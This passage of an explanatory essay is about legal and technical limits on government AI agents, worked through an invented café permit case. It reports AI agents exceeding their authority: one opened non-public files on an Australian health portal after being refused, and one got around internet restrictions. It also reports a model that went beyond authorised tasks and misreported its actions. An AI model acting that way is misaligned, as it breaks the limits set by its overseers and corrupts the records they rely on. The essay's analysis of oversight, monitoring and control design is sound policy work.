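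| Part of the mandate | What the council authorises | What the engineers build |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted acts | Asking once for a missing document; granting a permit when all three conditions hold and nobody has objected | One function that sends a set form, and one that issues a permit only after separate code has confirmed the conditions |
| Data access | Reading the food register, the insurance certificate, the site plan and any objections | Read-only access to those records, and only for cafés with an open application |
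| Acts reserved to an official | Refusals, conditions, exceptions to the 1.8 metres and withdrawals of permits | No function for any of these; the agent can only put the file in the officer's queue |
| Expiry | Authority until 30 June 2028, or until an amendment to the permit rules takes effect | Access that stops working on that date, and a switch that the city's lawyers control |
| Record | The time, facts and rule behind each act, with a copy for the applicant | A log that the surrounding system writes and the agent cannot edit |

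Without a refusal function, an agent that misreads a file cannot turn the café down. The engineers could instead connect the agent to the whole licensing system and instruct it never to refuse anyone, but it could still issue refusals, and the city would depend on the model to follow the instruction every time.

Giving a system only the access its task requires, known as "least-privilege" access, is ordinary security practice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, warns in guidance on AI in cyber defence that excessive system access and automated actions without adequate safeguards can create new routes for attack. Digital Watch's *Australia's ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence* lists least-privilege access among the agency's recommendations.

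Permissions are cruder than law, however. The function that sends forms does not distinguish useful requests from pointless ones. Without a limit, the agent could ask Nadia Karim, an invented café owner, for one paper after another until the summer was over, which would amount to a refusal. The limit of one request prevents this, but only because somebody foresaw the problem. Engineers also have to decide whether the 1.8 metres includes the space around a tree, and their answer applies to every café in the city. A lawyer should therefore approve each row, and the city should publish the table so that Nadia can check the agent's actions against it.

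The table has no row for Nadia's own override. The city could add a box to the application form that applicants tick to ask for an official. If Nadia ticked it, the agent would lose access to her file and could not continue with her case while she waited for the official.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had already been refused certain data, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that the government did not believe the agent had reached personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Cyprus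 Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its models "took actions we did not intend".

The access took place on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, while reviewing the activity of models in training, and took another 30 days to tell the government. The government's systems had not detected the access.

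In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

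The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain finds it hard to balance this persistence with respect for limits, because an agent that pushes through obstacles may also push through limits. A city would face the same trade-off, since it would want an agent that can cope with a badly scanned site plan but stops at a locked database. Buyers under pressure to show quick results, as in the UAE's two-year programme, may give more weight to persistence.

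These were a developer's agents, in training or internal testing, and no government had given them public powers. The press accounts of Astra's tests give no failure rate, so they cannot show how often a permit agent would exceed its mandate. An agency would also normally use a released product with narrower tools. The incidents are still relevant to public use because agencies are likely to buy models from the same developers.

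They suggest that a city should enforce the limits outside the model. In the Australian case, the agent kept searching after its request was refused. Astra's inaccurate reports are also a reason to have the surrounding system write the log instead of the agent. If the agent wrote the log, Nadia's lawyer might read a false account of how it handled her application.

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that tests should examine how agents carry out their tasks as well as whether they complete them. The city could run the permit agent on 200 invented applications and check which records it opened for each. An agent that reaches the right answer every time but looks up the café owner's tax debts along the way should fail.

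Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent in the Medicare incident broke no current Australian law. But the federal police said they did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether one took place. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to require AI companies to report such incidents and to create a regulator that can impose penalties, with legislation due next year, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so other public bodies cannot learn from them.

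The legal question would be simpler for a government agent. If the permit agent opened Nadia's tax file, the city would have acted without legal authority, even if no one had committed a crime.

### A register of agents and a check on each act

The most detailed proposal for combining legal and technical limits is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture of November 2026. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

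Under their design, an independent public registry would list the permit agent and name the city as the legal person responsible for it. The city would attach the agent's mandate as a "smart legal instrument", a legal text that software can also apply. A component called a "legal interlock" would check each of the agent's acts against this text and block any that the text does not allow. If the agent contacted an insurer to confirm Nadia's cover, it would present a credential proving its authority. The city could revoke that authority at any time, and the agent could then no longer act.

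The instrument could also refer to the legislation in force each time the agent acts. This might have prevented the unlawful cancellations that affected jobseekers, if someone had entered the amendment in a form the software could apply.

For decisions that need a person, the responsible official would write down her judgment in advance where she can, and the agent would pass other cases to her. The paper also deals with delegation, approvals and failures of the escalation channel. For example, the official may be ill for three weeks while objections to permits pile up. A carelessly drafted instrument might let the agent grant the permits once a deadline had passed, so the neighbours would lose their hearing, while a better one would send the files to a deputy.

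Much of this resembles the city's table of permissions. The main addition is a role for outsiders. An insurer or another agency could verify the agent's authority without trusting the city, and a registry independent of both would hold the record. Blycha and colleagues oppose letting AI companies run this infrastructure, because the companies would be judging their own conduct.

The design depends on the wording of the mandate it enforces. If the council authorised "any step connected with pavement permits", the interlock would allow nearly everything, and the registry would record the overly wide mandate as written. Vague terms are also hard to enforce. If the interlock uses a language model to interpret "undue nuisance", it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

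The design is also weak against agents outside the system, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that how much it reduces harm depends on how many participants register. It would have stopped the OpenAI agent only if OpenAI had registered the agent and run it behind an interlock, or if the Australian portal had shut out unregistered agents. The portal failed to keep one agent away from non-public files, so a rule about which agents to admit would not have been enough without better security.

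No government runs the proposed registry. Blycha and colleagues say a version of the design is being simulated at a supercomputing facility to compare the harm agents cause with and without its controls. They have not yet published results, and a simulation would show little about whether a busy licensing office could write good instruments.

### Supervision by the staff who know the work

People still need to notice when the technical limits on an agent fail. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* whether public bodies are organised to supervise agents. They named five tasks: coordinating departments that share an agent, testing it before use, securing it, monitoring what it does, and auditing the whole arrangement.

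The officials they interviewed described a different routine. Separate units for data protection, cyber security and accessibility examine a project when something specific happens, such as the addition of a new feature or kind of data. They can veto the project, but supervision generally stops once they approve it. Some project teams scaled back their plans before consulting these units because they expected a fight. This may have prevented some risky uses, but it also means the people with legal knowledge join late.

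Approval before launch works poorly for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps a day. If the permit agent handles 60 applications a day and takes 12 steps on each, it produces 720 log entries, and an officer would need six hours to review them at 30 seconds each. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the departments that use agents to do much of the daily supervision, with some central coordination. A licensing officer is more likely than a security specialist to notice that the agent has misunderstood a site plan.

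The researchers also recommend separate tools for the two groups, and screens that licensing staff help to design. Where an old computer system does not record every step, a person should be able to take over. In practice, the officer could see all objections, a random sample of granted permits, and any attempt to open a record outside the agent's list, rather than all 720 entries.

But the plan adds work for people who already have too much. Interviewees said that staff outside digital units often have few digital skills and see overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. The officer may also come to defer to the agent, as reviewers of simpler systems have done. Schmitz and colleagues recognise that the technology may influence its overseers, which is one reason they want to keep some central control.

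Their evidence is thin because it comes from interviews with six German officials, all of whom had taken an AI course that the first author coordinated, and nobody tested the new structure on a working agent. Some interviewees had worked in mixed teams of legal, technical and operational staff and reported more successful projects, so parts of the proposal have been tried in ordinary digital projects, but not with agents.

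Developers have tried continuous monitoring. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests. He said this was why it had informed New South Wales within 48 hours of another unauthorised access. The monitoring did not prevent that access, but the notice came much faster than after the Medicare incident, when OpenAI took 84 days to email the government.

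An alarm also has to lead to action. In a separate incident on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring took 15 minutes to flag an agent that had got around its internet restrictions, and the company took about two and a half hours more to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A permit agent that decided a case every three minutes would handle 50 cases in two and a half hours. The city could let the alarm suspend the agent automatically, though false alarms would then cause some delays.

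### New authority for each new use

Suppose the permit agent works well for a year, and the finance department asks it to look for cafés that owe local taxes. An engineer could add the tax records in an afternoon. Nadia, who gave the city a site plan to get four tables, would then be part of a tax investigation. To prevent this, the council could limit the agent's authority to the listed uses and require a new decision for any other use.

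*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, develops this approach for cities. Mushkani argues that a city should commission an AI system as it commissions a street, evaluate it, and periodically commission it again. His purchasing rules include clauses on updates and expiry, and triggers that require a new decision on a system. Such contract clauses give the city some power over the supplier as well as its own staff. For example, if the supplier replaced the model behind the permit agent, the contract could require new tests before the agent issued another permit.

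*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the US Congress decide whether to allow the most dangerous federal uses of AI. Congress would first prohibit advanced AI in certain fields, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. The president could then propose a particular system, with its safeguards, test results, users and permitted purposes. Congress would negotiate changes and vote on an ordinary law permitting that system, and the prohibition would still apply to all others.

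The approval could have an expiry date and become void if the government ignored a safeguard. It could permit security fixes and a better interface without another vote, but not new and riskier uses. This partly addresses the complaint that narrow mandates are too rigid. In the café case, the city could correct a spelling mistake in the agent's forms on its own, but it would have to take the tax search back to the council.

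It is not always clear whether a change to an agent needs a council vote. If the agent moves from café tables to market stalls, its task is almost the same but it affects new people. If the supplier installs a stronger model, the agent may behave quite differently even though its listed use stays the same. Sending every such change to the council would overwhelm it, and councillors who approve 40 changes in an evening are unlikely to read them. The city could require a vote when a change adds a purpose, a source of data, a group of people or a power to decide against someone, and require published tests for other changes.

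O'Keefe considers the objection that Congress is too divided and lacks the expertise for this task. He proposes a new research office with its own technical specialists, partly divided between majority and minority staff. He concedes that this might not be enough to make Congress act. Expiry dates are also a problem, because an agency that has dismissed its permit staff cannot easily stop using the agent when the agent's authority runs out. Legislators who distrust the agent would then have to choose between renewing its authority and closing the service. An agency should therefore have to keep enough trained staff to take over the agent's work.

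O'Keefe's plan would not cover most benefits and permits, because his candidate list concerns threats to liberty and he would exempt "narrow" AI systems, which probably include simple programs such as Robodebt's averaging software. The plan has not become law. In Mushkani's field studies of how Montréal residents judge streets and images, the residents agreed more on some visible features than on social qualities such as inclusivity. This finding helps in deciding whom to consult, but the studies did not test whether recommissioning prevents scope creep.

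### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

All of these controls assume that the people who run the agent want it to stay within the law. O'Keefe has also argued for designing government AI systems to follow the law even when their superiors order otherwise. He notes that a government needs staff to carry out its orders, and that soldiers and civil servants may resist an abuse because they have their own values, a duty to obey the law, and reason to fear prosecution. An agent built for perfect obedience would not resist.

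Suppose a mayor tells the licensing office to delay permits for cafés that displayed his opponent's posters. If six clerks handle the permits, he needs all of them to cooperate or keep quiet. One might ask for the order in writing, and another might call a journalist. An obedient AI agent could sort through 400 cafés to find the ones to delay in a few minutes, and nobody outside the mayor's office would need to know.

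Human resistance is unreliable. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities objected to some of the grant cancellations but could not stop them, and government lawyers' doubts in 2014 did not prevent Robodebt. Still, both left written evidence. If an agent replaced the staff, a later investigator might find no such record unless its designers had built it to refuse and the surrounding system kept a log.

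The difficulty is deciding whose view of the law the agent should follow. If it uses its own reading, the company that trained it gains influence over how the city applies its bylaws. A single misreading would also affect every case, and could block a lawful policy that voters had chosen. If it follows the agency's view, the mayor can get an unlawful order carried out by finding a legal adviser who will approve it. An agent that deferred to the department would have carried out Robodebt. Court rulings are a better guide, but they usually come late and leave many questions open.

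A narrower duty to refuse avoids much of this problem. The permit agent could reject orders that fall outside its recorded mandate, that a court has forbidden, or that openly use a prohibited ground such as political opinion. If it detected a less obvious legal problem, it would pause and send the file to the officer. She could still make and sign the decision herself, so the agent would not have a veto over the city. The surrounding system would send a record of each refusal to an outside auditor. The agent should not contact the police or a newspaper on its own initiative, because that would also exceed its mandate.

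Even an agent that always followed the law could help the mayor if he were more careful. He could order strict inspections of 30 cafés, listed only by address, without mentioning the posters. Every inspection might be lawful, and only a comparison with the other 370 cafés would reveal the pattern. O'Keefe acknowledges that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. This is one reason he wants Congress to examine each important system as a whole, including how it handles legal grey areas, much as senators question a nominee about past conduct.

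The case for a duty to refuse is strong when an order is plainly illegal, because a mistaken refusal does little harm if an official can still act in her own name. The case is much weaker where lawyers reasonably disagree. The idea is still only a proposal, and O'Keefe describes no government system that works this way. Astra's results suggest that building one would be hard. A user's limits on a single task are usually much simpler than a body of law, yet OpenAI's model did not follow them reliably enough for the company to release it.
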